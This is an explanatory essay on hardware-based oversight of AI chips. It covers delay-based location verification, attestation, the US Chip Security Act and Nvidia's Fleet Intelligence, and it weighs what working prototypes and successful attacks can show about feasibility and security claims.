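# Working prototypes and successful attacks as evidence about hardware-based AI oversight

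## Hardware-based AI oversight and the two kinds of demonstration

Hardware-based AI oversight uses the specialised chips that train and run AI systems to check, and sometimes limit, what people do with AI. Proposals range from a chip that reports roughly where it is to a chip that will not work without a valid licence. Since May 2025 the US Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act, which could make location reports a condition of selling advanced AI chips abroad.

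Supporters and opponents of the Act disagree about what tests of the technology have shown. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, points to working prototypes of location checks on Nvidia's H100, a chip common in AI data centres. Technology and semiconductor trade associations reply, in a letter the Fund quotes, that the technology is untested and must first be "validated at a global deployment scale". On that view, a prototype running in conditions its builders chose proves little. Security researchers run a different kind of test, in which they attack the protections inside a processor and publish the result when those protections fail.

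Advanced chips attract interest because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make, whereas software and data can be copied freely. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) names Nvidia for design, TSMC for fabrication and ASML for manufacturing equipment. It also cites an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules aimed at these chips would leave almost all other computing alone.

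### What the mechanisms do

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built on an AI chip's hardware or firmware (the low-level software that operates the chip) that reports on, verifies or limits the chip's use. O'Gara and colleagues note that some mechanisms may need only a firmware or driver update that uses existing security features, rather than new silicon. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) sorts 20 proposals, some broader than this definition, into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and grades each on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The grades vary widely, so a test of one mechanism is weak evidence of another's readiness.

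Location verification means checking roughly where a chip is, usually from how fast it answers a server at a known place. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) describes the version now under discussion in Washington, in which several reference servers around the world time a signal's journey to the chip and back. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes *t* seconds, the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server, or within about 1,000 if the signal went through optical fibre, where light travels at about two thirds of that speed. Network congestion or a deliberate pause can make a near chip look far away, so the method is much better at confirming that a chip is close to a server than at locating one that replies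 slowly or not at all.

Timing shows only that something near the server replied. To tie the reply to a particular chip, the server needs an attestation, which is a statement about the chip's identity and configuration that the chip signs with a key it holds. In a typical scheme, the manufacturer places a secret key in each chip and vouches for the matching public key. When the chip starts up, it computes a digital fingerprint of the firmware it has loaded. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs the fingerprint and the number together. The verifier then checks the signature against the public key and the fingerprint against a list of approved versions. The random number prevents anyone from passing off an old reply as a new one. The scheme depends on the secret key staying inside the chip, because anyone with a copy can sign as the chip.

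Attestation can also cover what a chip runs. O'Gara and colleagues discuss reports on how much computation or which techniques a training run used, which an outside auditor could verify without seeing the model. Such reports usually involve a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor meant to protect code and data from whoever runs the machine. Cloud customers already use these environments to keep their data private from the servers' owner. They are attractive for oversight because the measuring code could run inside them, out of reach of the chip's owner.

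Licensing goes further than reporting, because a chip designed to require a licence performs operations only while it holds valid cryptographic permission. In one design that Ansari reviews, thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip each hold a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100, but Ansari also cites an assessment that found no functional prototype of such on-chip mechanisms. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips, still told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted rules to stop chips from booting without a proper export licence. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), he plans a bill for 2027 that would require every advanced processor to verify its licence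 before connecting.

### When the holder of the chip is the adversary

Most computer security assumes that a device's owner wants its protections to hold. Someone who banks by phone, for example, wants the phone's encryption to work. In oversight, the party holding the chip may be the adversary. A buyer of smuggled chips wants them to appear to be in another country, such as Malaysia, and a developer who has exceeded an agreed limit wants the chips to report a smaller training run. Because these parties physically possess the chips, they can open the server, control its power and network connection, buy spare chips to practise on, and work for months without inspection.

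O'Gara and colleagues conclude that mechanisms must withstand skilled, well-resourced attackers, potentially including states. This is far harder than working correctly for a cooperative owner, and a mechanism that does the latter may still fail against an attacker. One example from Ansari is software that recognises AI training from signs such as power draw and network traffic. It has reached 95% accuracy across ten model architectures in cooperative cloud environments, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their workloads. Ansari therefore rates it as deployable now where users cooperate, but as still needing engineering work where they do not.

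Security engineers handle this difference with a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what access and resources they have, and what they want. Ansari distinguishes commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and nation states. One threat model might describe a reseller with 500 chips and no laboratory who needs to pass a remote location check for a year. Another might describe an intelligence service that can dismantle any number of chips to extract one key. The claim that a chip is secure has no definite meaning unless it specifies which of these attackers the chip is secure against.

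### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Act responds to smuggling. US export rules already require a licence for advanced AI chips, but sellers and regulators have limited ways to track where a chip goes after delivery. El Español reports that on 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested a man whom they accuse of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China under paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore.

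Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). Its lead sponsor is Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican. The original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification (Rep. Huizenga's office, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). By August, Huizenga had extended the deadline to a year (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, 2025). The version he offered in June 2026 keeps the one-year deadline but requires chips to have a mechanism that "enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" to a destination of concern, which includes any country under a US arms embargo (Huizenga, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Location verification is now one way to meet this requirement.

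The June text accepts four kinds of mechanism:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic certifications that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another body that Commerce considers reliable;
- "ping-based" location verification, the timing method described above, through a trusted server and secure software or firmware;
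- any other mechanism, or combination, that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that a chip has not been diverted.

The bill confusingly calls the certifications "attestations", though they are a company's statements about its stock, not signatures from a chip. Only one of the three named options, the ping-based check, is a hardware-enabled mechanism, so Commerce could in principle implement the Act with auditors and paperwork, regardless of what the prototypes can do. The choice still matters for enforcement. Infobae, citing *MIT Technology Review*, calls the ping-based option the hardest to evade and says the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, found it the cheapest.

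The requirement covers AI chips for data centres that companies export, re-export or move within a foreign country, but not chips inside the United States. Commerce would begin an assessment on the day of enactment, report to Congress within 210 days, propose regulations within 270 days and issue a final rule within a year. It could set different requirements for different regions and parties according to the risk of diversion. The text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (a function that disables a chip outside a permitted area) or physical changes to hardware for location checks. A check that found a chip in the wrong country would therefore alert officials but not disable the chip.

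In a second stage, within two years of enactment and annually for three years after that, Commerce would have to assess possible improvements, including how susceptible each method is to tampering and what it would cost to defeat at scale. It could then require stronger mechanisms. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the version that left committee would require ten additional staff and cost the government $12 million through 2031.

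That version passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. By November the negotiation had moved to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, and The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate's draft already contained the measure. People familiar with the talks told Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed in early December to include it in the final package. They described the changes to the bill as minimal. As of 4 December 2026 the final text was not public and the Act was not law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year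 for half a century.

### Two kinds of demonstration, two kinds of claim

A *working demonstration* is a test in which a mechanism does its job under stated conditions. For example, engineers might install location software on an H100 in a Frankfurt data centre and use timed replies to correctly place the chip in or near Germany. A *breaking demonstration* is a test in which an attacker makes a mechanism fail under stated conditions. For example, a researcher with an H100 on a laboratory bench might get it to sign a false report about its firmware. In both cases, the stated conditions are part of the result, including the chip model, the software version, who had access to what, and for how long.

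People also use these tests to support or challenge two kinds of claim. A *feasibility claim* is that a mechanism can be built and made to work in at least some conditions (for example, "software can show which country an H100 is in, provided the owner installs it and doesn't tamper with it"). A *security claim* is that no attacker of a stated kind can make the mechanism fail (for example, "no smuggler with physical possession of the chip and a million dollars to spend can make it appear to be in another country"). The security claim covers every attack open to that smuggler, including those nobody has thought of yet.

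The public dispute over the Act has mostly been about feasibility. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said in November that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him they could implement the requirements. His account is the only evidence of that conversation. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

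Nvidia soon provided better evidence when it announced on 30 November that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips a customer has and where they are. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors, according to the company's count in CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That makes it hard to keep calling location tracking infeasible. However, the figure does not measure how accurate the reported locations are or how well the tool works when a customer tries to deceive it.

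The Act would require more than feasibility. Saying that a check gives "reliable verification" that nobody has diverted a chip is a security claim, because its truth depends on what people who divert chips can do to the check. That claim still has no threat model. Huizenga's June text mentions threat models once, in a list of research that Commerce should support, where necessary, when it considers improvements.

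## Why one attack can refute a security claim and one working test cannot prove it

Security claims and feasibility claims have different logical forms. A security claim covers every attack of a stated kind:

> For every attack within the threat model, the mechanism holds.

A feasibility claim needs only one favourable case:

> There are conditions in which the mechanism works.

One successful attack within the threat model refutes a security claim, no matter how many earlier attacks failed. A working prototype proves that a mechanism is feasible, even if earlier prototypes failed, but it doesn't prove that the mechanism is secure. For example, if a location check correctly places an H100 in Frankfurt while nobody is trying to fool it, the test shows that the check can work, but not that it would withstand an attack. If someone later fools the check, that refutes its security but doesn't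 change the fact that it worked in Frankfurt.

People who deny these claims make claims of their own, with the logic reversed:

| Claim | What it says | What one demonstration can do |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | The mechanism works in some conditions | One working test proves it |
| Infeasible | The mechanism works in no conditions | One working test refutes it |
| Secure | The mechanism holds against every attack in the threat model | One successful attack refutes it |
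| Insecure | Some attack in the threat model succeeds | One successful attack proves it |

Failed tests and failed attacks do not settle any of these claims, because the prototype's builders may have made a mistake or the attacker may have chosen the wrong attack.

A threat model usually describes an attacker, and nobody can list everything an attacker might try. Testers therefore usually can't prove a security claim by trying every attack it covers, though they might if the threat model listed only five attacks.

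### Popper on swans and Dijkstra on bugs

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1930s that one black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans can prove it. He concluded that a scientific theory must be refutable, because a theory compatible with every possible observation gives us no information about the world.

Popper's standard favours precise claims, which are easier to refute. *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (Herley and van Oorschot, 2017) illustrates this with the claim that no true Scotsman puts sugar in his porridge, which nobody can refute until "true" is defined. The Chip Security Act's phrase "reliable verification" is similarly vague because it has no threat model.

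Around 1970 the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about software: testing can show that a program has bugs, but never that it has none. There are too many cases to try. A routine that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer testing a billion per second would need almost 600 years to try them all. *Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024), a philosophical paper on what can reliably be said about a system's security, gives a recent example. After years of automated testing of Suricata, an open-source program that detects network intrusions, someone reading the code by hand found a one-line bug that could have let an attacker disable it.

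A fault that affects one input in a billion may hardly matter to ordinary users, who encounter it only by chance. An attacker looks for that input and, after finding it, can use it every time.

### Herley's argument

Most security specialists accept that tests cannot prove a system secure. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) draws the less familiar conclusion that tests cannot prove a security measure unnecessary either.

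Herley starts from the fact that security concerns the future. Calling a password secure means saying that nobody will guess it. People can observe a break-in, but not that one will never happen. Herley says he used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. The password may have been secure, or nobody may have tried to guess it yet.

A security measure is *sufficient* if every system that has it is secure, so a successful attack on one such system refutes a claim of sufficiency. A measure is *necessary* if every secure system has it. Refuting a claim of necessity would take a secure system without the measure, and nobody can produce this counterexample because nobody can observe that a system is secure.

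In symbols, let *Y* be the set of secure systems and *X* the set of systems that have the measure. "Sufficient" means *X* ⊆ *Y*, which a successful attack can refute by revealing a member of *X* outside *Y*. "Necessary" means *Y* ⊆ *X*, and refuting it requires a known member of *Y* outside *X*, but no observation can identify any member of *Y*.

As a result, every new attack, real or imagined, is a reason to add a countermeasure, but no observation is a reason to remove one. Mistakes therefore accumulate, and the full list of requirements can become impossible to meet. Herley cites a calculation that someone who followed the advice to use a different random password for each of 100 accounts would have to remember 4,525 random bits, which is equivalent to memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi.

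Chip rules could develop in the same way. Suppose an attack on a location check leads the Commerce Department to require tamper-resistant casings, and a firmware update later fixes the flaw. Nobody could then show that the casings were unnecessary. If a chip without a casing had never failed a check, it might be secure, or it might be that no capable attacker had tried to break it yet.

Threat models have the same bias: experience can show that the assumed attacker is too weak, but never that it is too strong. If a threat model assumes that smugglers cannot extract a chip's key, one smuggler who does so proves it wrong. No observation can disprove the opposite assumption, because smugglers who have never extracted a key might still do so later.

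Herley considers whether it would help for regulators to define security as meeting a fixed list of goals, which auditors can check. But an attacker may use a method that the list leaves out, and nobody can show that every goal on the list is necessary. Claiming only that a measure *improves* security does not solve the problem either. Passengers fare the same with or without lifeboats until a ship sinks, so equal outcomes do not show that lifeboats are useless.

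It helps to say in advance when the measure should make a visible difference. The claim that location checks improve enforcement is almost impossible to refute, but a prediction that surprise inspections next year will find fewer missing chips at sites with location checks than at similar sites without them could turn out to be false.

Herley also assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it occurs. This is reasonable for bank accounts, where money goes missing, but less so for chip oversight, because a successful deception leaves the same record as an honest reply. Only someone who knows independently where the chip is can detect the failure, and even a site visit may not reveal it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, over an alleged scheme to deceive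 on-site inspectors about servers that had already gone to China. A record with no known failures is therefore even weaker evidence for a location check than fifteen years without a known problem are for a password.

### Honest chips must pass and dishonest chips must fail

The theory of interactive proofs, in which one party tries to convince another that a statement is true, offers a more exact way to describe what a check must do. It separates two properties. For a location check they are:

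- *completeness*: if the chip is where it should be and its holder cooperates, it passes with probability at least 1 − *ε*;
- *soundness*: if the chip is somewhere else, it passes with probability at most *δ*, whatever its holder does within the threat model.

Here *ε* and *δ* are error rates that the designers want to keep small. Soundness is a security claim because it covers anything the chip's holder might do. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a check that approves every chip has perfect completeness and one that rejects every chip has perfect soundness.

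Avellar and Grunewald define verification as obtaining information that determines, with a high degree of confidence, whether someone has violated export controls. Export enforcement needs both soundness, so that it catches diverted chips, and completeness, so that false alarms don't overwhelm investigators. If 1% of compliant chips failed each round of checks, a fleet of 100,000 compliant chips would produce 1,000 false alarms per round. O'Gara and colleagues list open research questions about both properties, including how to minimise false positives and how to stop a chip's owner from reading its private key.

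Prototypes mostly test completeness, because their builders can measure it with cooperative chips. For example, Tee and Happel (2026) built the system in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* to address a weakness in key-based checks. They note that Nvidia did not design its Confidential Compute protections to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access. Someone who extracted a chip's key could move the chip and leave behind a decoy that uses the key to answer checks.

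Tee and Happel propose to recognise the chip itself by small manufacturing differences. The server sends the chip a random number, which sets up a race between its processing units to update a shared counter. The order in which the units reach the counter varies from chip to chip, so it can serve as a fingerprint. The server compares this fingerprint with those the same chip produced from the same random number before it was sold.

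To test the idea, Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200 chips through a cloud provider and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two random numbers, for a total of 480 runs. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%. These results show that the method is feasible and give a first estimate of its completeness, but they still want tests on more chips, across a range of temperatures and after transport.

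The experiment did not test soundness, meaning that nobody without live access to the chip can produce the right fingerprint in time. Tee and Happel say establishing this would probably take several rounds of red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. Accuracy figures cannot replace such tests, because even perfect accuracy on cooperative chips would not show whether anyone could finish a run faster. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, so a holder who found a way to finish 1% sooner would gain 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal at the speed of light to travel to a chip 4,350 kilometres further away and back.

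The absence of known attacks does not prove a security claim either. Ansari rates software-based location checks as feasible in the near term and calls dedicated spoofing infrastructure at scale "a theoretical concern". That may accurately describe what attackers have done so far, but the soundness of the checks depends on what attackers could do. Böhme points out that a system may appear secure only because nobody has had a reason to attack it. Few people have a reason to defeat a location check before any rule depends on it.

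Researchers in other fields also substitute one kind of test for the other. *Biological Complexity and Cryptographic Secrecy*, an audit of 12 studies of biologically derived encryption keys, examined 24 security claims and found none fully supported. Several studies used randomness tests as evidence of strength. A key that passes such a test looks random, but an attacker might still be able to reproduce it.

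### Why refutations are open to dispute

In practice, people dispute whether a flaw refutes a security claim, sometimes with good reason, although Böhme calls a single flaw "undisputable evidence" against such a claim. An attack on a chip tests the security claim together with assumptions, for example that the chip was genuine and undamaged, that it ran the current firmware, and that the attacker had no more access than the threat model allows. A successful attack shows that the claim and the assumptions cannot all be true, but not which of them is false. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine thesis, and Herley and van Oorschot include it among the known difficulties with Popper's account.

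Sometimes the assumption is at fault. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets. They predicted where an unknown planet should be, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They later defended Newton's laws the same way when Mercury strayed from its predicted path, but the planet they looked for did not exist. Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained Mercury's orbit.

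A chipmaker can defend a security claim in a similar way, for instance by replying that the claim never covered attackers with physical access. This defense is legitimate if the narrower claim is still precise enough for a later attack to refute. But the narrower claim may not be much use for oversight, where the adversary holds the chip.

Herley and van Oorschot complain that papers reporting attacks often fail to say which belief the attack tests. An attack that needs physical access does not refute the security claims of a chipmaker that never promised to resist such attacks, but it can refute a regulator's claim that the same chip will report truthfully from a smuggler's warehouse.

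A reported attack can also be wrong. Testers might misconfigure a chip, or work on an engineering sample that lacks protections the retail version has. Other teams therefore need to repeat the result. Herley and van Oorschot note that a large effort to reproduce psychology findings found a significant effect in only 40% of cases. They also quote a 2010 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, which found that security researchers had no generally accepted way of reporting experiments so that others could reproduce them. An attack should be easier to confirm than most psychology findings, since a second team only has to make the same chip model fail under the same conditions.

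### Improving claims through counterexamples

A mathematical proof can cover every case at once, but it can still leave part of a security claim unproven. For example, the distance limit in a location check follows from the speed of light, so it holds even against attacks that nobody has thought of, but it does not show that the right chip replied.

Proofs about whole systems depend on many such assumptions. Böhme gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof. Four years after researchers proved that it kept data confidential, the Spectre attack violated that guarantee. An attacker needed only to be able to run software on the same processor. The proof's model had left out execution time, which seL4's developers now need to account for. Böhme also cites researchers who studied two embedded trusted execution environments with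 formal security proofs. They identified nine assumptions behind the proofs and showed that an attacker could exploit every one.

Some designers acknowledge these limits. In the late 1990s, the team behind DFC, a cipher proposed as the US encryption standard, offered a proof that the cipher resisted certain attacks. NIST, the US standards agency, reported in its *Status Report on the First Round* that other researchers then applied attacks that the proof's model did not cover to reduced versions of DFC. Its designers conceded that provable security was "not a panacea outside its domain of applicability".

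Böhme still considers proofs and protections useful. Drawing on Popper and on Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who argued that even mathematical theorems develop through proofs and refutations, he proposes that security claims should develop in the same way. Developers build a protection, then look for evidence against it, for example by paying outsiders to report flaws. When they find a flaw, they fix the system and work out why the protection missed it. They then change the protection to handle the most general version of the flaw, and start looking again. Böhme compares protections to a fishing net. Some fish will slip through any net, but nets are still useful and their makers can keep improving them.

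On this view, the significance of an attack depends on whether the maker can repair the mechanism afterwards. Repair is harder for chips than for most software. A manufacturer can issue new firmware for chips already abroad, but it cannot replace their silicon remotely, and a smuggler will not want to install an update that improves a location check. The verifier can reject any chip that reports the old firmware, but this fails if the attacker has extracted the chip's key and can sign a report that names the new version.

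Böhme's procedure is also a form of Herley's ratchet, because each round strengthens a protection or adds a property to check, and no step tests whether an earlier addition was necessary. The reviews that the Chip Security Act would require could develop the same way, but they would also cover the cost of defeating each method at scale. Testers can at least estimate that cost with and without a given requirement. If the requirement barely changes the cost, Commerce would have a reason to drop the requirement.

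## The case that working prototypes show enough to proceed

Supporters of the Chip Security Act first rebut the claim that chip tracking can't be done, since one working prototype is enough to refute it. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* cites the H100 prototypes and Nvidia's own description of software-based location verification as "technically feasible to develop". A companion page, *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, presents the same evidence under the heading "Location Verification Is Proven Technology".

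The Fund also objects to the demand for validation at global scale before any mandate. It calls this a Catch-22, because the trade associations oppose deployment and then cite the lack of deployment as evidence against the technology. Waiting also allows more time for smuggling. The Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 AI chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, into China in 2024.

Supporters argue that officials know so little now that even a fallible check would help. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first sale abroad. A prototype doesn't show that a check would withstand a determined smuggler, and supporters often don't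 claim that it would. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a mechanism that makes evasion more expensive can be valuable even if evasion remains possible.

This claim is weaker than saying the mechanism is secure, and one successful attack doesn't refute it. But supporting it requires evidence about how much evasion would cost and which smugglers would pay, which a test on a chip whose operator cooperates can't provide.

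### How delay-based location verification works

Brass and Aarne set out the method in 2024, in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank that also published Avellar and Grunewald's work. Brass and Aarne preferred timing to GPS because satellite signals may not reach chips inside data centres and because researchers have faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment. An unsigned design document with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, adds practical detail. Put together, the procedure runs as follows:

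1. The chip's owner opens the data centre's firewall to *landmarks*, which are trusted servers at known places.
2. A landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key. Most AI chips can't run the exchange themselves, so the server's ordinary processor passes the messages along.
4. The landmark stops the clock, checks the signature and converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance. It repeats the measurement, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest time, because congestion can only lengthen a trip.
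5. Other landmarks do the same. Each maximum distance defines a circle around a landmark, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.
6. The verifier compares results over hours or days, and flags a chip only if suspicious readings persist.

At about 200 kilometres per millisecond in fibre, a round trip of 5 milliseconds puts whatever answered within 500 kilometres of the landmark.

Suppose a company with a licence to run chips in Singapore moves them to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. Their replies to a landmark in Singapore would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre, and at least 17 even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. If the rule required a reply within 10 milliseconds, chips in Shenzhen would fail no matter what network their holder built. The margin is much smaller where permitted and forbidden places lie close together:

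| Places | Distance | Shortest round trip in fibre | Shortest round trip in vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17 ms |
| Seoul and Qingdao | 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |
| Gdansk and Kaliningrad | 100 km | 1 ms | 0.7 ms |

Real signals take longer than these minimums because internet traffic rarely follows a straight line. IAPS illustrates this with measured times to a landmark in Osaka. The one-way time from a data centre in Tokyo was 4.665 milliseconds, which gives a maximum distance of 933 kilometres, although the cities are only about 400 kilometres apart. That limit still makes a location in China implausible. The time from a data centre in Shanghai was 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a maximum of 4,848 kilometres. A circle of that radius around Osaka contains all of Japan as well as Shanghai, so the verifier can't tell which country the chip is in and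 has a reason to investigate.

The verifier also has to choose how to convert time into distance. The speed of light in a vacuum gives a limit that nobody can beat, but it makes every circle 50% wider than the fibre limit does. After trying the vacuum limit on real measurements, IAPS warned that the check might fail to clear honest chips in more than half of cases.

The unsigned design instead calibrates the conversion from signal time to distance. Landmarks time signals to one another, and the verifier fits a curve that covers about 95% of the results. Published studies cited in the design located machines to within about 100 kilometres in Europe using 80 landmarks, and with similar precision in the United States using 450. However, the curve describes ordinary internet connections, so a holder with a private fibre line could reply faster than the curve implies. A calibrated check is therefore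 more precise but less certain than one that relies only on physical limits.

The CAIS Action Fund's figure of about 50 miles (80 kilometres) is slightly better than those research results. The smuggling routes that worry Congress run largely through Southeast Asia, where networks differ. According to the design's text, accuracy in permitted countries needs to be tested empirically.

Timing locates whatever holds the signing key, so even a very accurate check fails if someone copies the key out of the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for AI hardware with stronger built-in protections, says that location checks need only a reliable proof of identity, but that physical protection for the key would make them much more trustworthy. In one version of the proposal, the device itself times its exchange with the landmark and reports only that it is in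 an allowed area, so its owner reveals less.

### The H100 prototype and Nvidia's own tools

Supporters describe the H100 prototype only briefly. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration whose landmarks ran on Google Cloud Run, an ordinary commercial hosting service. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype "rudimentary". Transformer, Avellar and Grunewald, and the CAIS Action Fund all omit the builders' names, the number of chips, the distances and the errors.

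On these accounts, the prototype supports the narrow claim that existing H100s can take part in timed checks with rented servers. The accounts don't show how often an honest chip would fail the checks, or whether anyone tried to deceive the system.

The prototype does bear on the argument about how long the work would take. Some critics told Congress that six months was unrealistic because major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already in its processors. If so, the work is mostly software and, by one IAPS estimate, could take as little as six months.

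Nvidia has since built such software. In December 2025 TRT World, a Turkish broadcaster, reported that the company had privately demonstrated an optional update that estimates a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The update relied on the chips' confidential-computing functions, which include attestation, and was due to appear first on Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. The report included no accuracy figures and described no tests against a dishonest customer.

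In a technical post in May, NVIDIA (2026) introduced the product that followed, Fleet Intelligence, as a way for data centres to see and optimise their GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips Nvidia sells for AI). According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), customers install an open-source program that sends data from their servers to Nvidia's cloud service. It works on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, as well as on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin. But TecnoAndroid describes cryptographic attestation, which ties a report to a particular chip, only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so any Hopper chips among the 100,000 that Nvidia counts may lack it.

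Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged the opt-in software unlikely to work as an anti-smuggling control because operators could decline to install it. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* instead took the same fact to show that a location service already exists but a requirement to use it is missing.

Nvidia began to impose that requirement in November 2026. Early in the month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. Participation was otherwise voluntary, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer. Nvidia went further on 30 November, announcing a requirement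 that covers foreign "neoclouds" (cloud providers that specialise in AI computing) and is meant to support BIS audits. CBS News reports that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

The rollout weakens the Catch-22 complaint. A company can evidently deploy such a tool widely without a law, and could use it to gather the evidence that opponents ask for. Nvidia hasn't published that evidence so far. TecnoAndroid reports that Nvidia gave no start date for the neocloud requirement and didn't explain how it would verify locations during audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties. The customers most likely to enrol are those with something to gain from Nvidia's approval, so even good results from them might be weak evidence about a shell company that plans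 to disappear.

### Placing a B200 within 44 kilometres

Alpay and Alpay (2026) published much more detail about their tests in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. They took the position of customers who rent a cloud GPU and want to check that they got the model and location they paid for. They recognised a GPU without a manufacturer's key, using small differences in how long its processing units take to reach its memory, and located the server by timing.

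Alpay and Alpay used RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices, to time connections from around the world to a server with a B200, a Blackwell chip. Of the 169 probes that got a response, one reported an impossibly short time for its registered position, so they discarded it. Together, the other 168 placed the server within 44 kilometres of the data centre the provider had named. The nearest probe measured a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which by itself puts the server within 79 kilometres of that probe.

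Alpay and Alpay then checked 11 other hypothetical server locations around the world. They could reject each one because at least one probe had received its reply too quickly for the server to be there. Nobody moved a server or faked a reply, so the test measured how well timing separates distant places when the host is honest.

The precision depended on how close the probes were. With a V100, an older Nvidia chip, 167 probes placed the server within 270 kilometres of its declared site, because the nearest reliable probe was farther away. An earlier run timed signals from a rented machine in Sofia to 30 reference points. Its tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometres, and it couldn't rule out Reykjavik. The paper reports 9 of 11 decoys as rejected, but its table lists only ten. A regulator that wanted 44-kilometre precision everywhere would need probes near every data centre that matters.

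The B200 test also did not directly link the GPU to its location. The probes timed replies from an open network port on the server, and the GPU's memory timings were measured separately and added to the same record. No probe timed a reply that only that GPU could have given. Alpay and Alpay argue that the memory fingerprint would expose a stand-in, but they did not test one that relayed messages. They describe the method as suitable for cooperative hosts and "not tamper-proof".

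### Recognising a chip and controlling a model

Alpay and Alpay compared the fingerprints of different GPU models and relied on earlier research for distinguishing GPUs of the same model. Tee and Happel tested that harder case with their 24 H200s. For each chip and each of two random numbers, they stored eight runs as a reference and tried to match the remaining two runs to it. In another test with eight chips and 16 random numbers, different numbers produced clearly different fingerprints, which is necessary to protect against replayed answers.

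Tee and Happel didn't measure location. A full location check would have to time the fingerprint across a network, and the chip would have to compute it in almost the same time on every run. In their 2.9-second runs, a variation of 0.1% could hide 290 kilometres of distance through fibre. They don't report how much the run time varied. They suggest developing many fingerprint programs and holding some in reserve, so that someone who has learned to fake the known ones can't be sure which program the next check will use.

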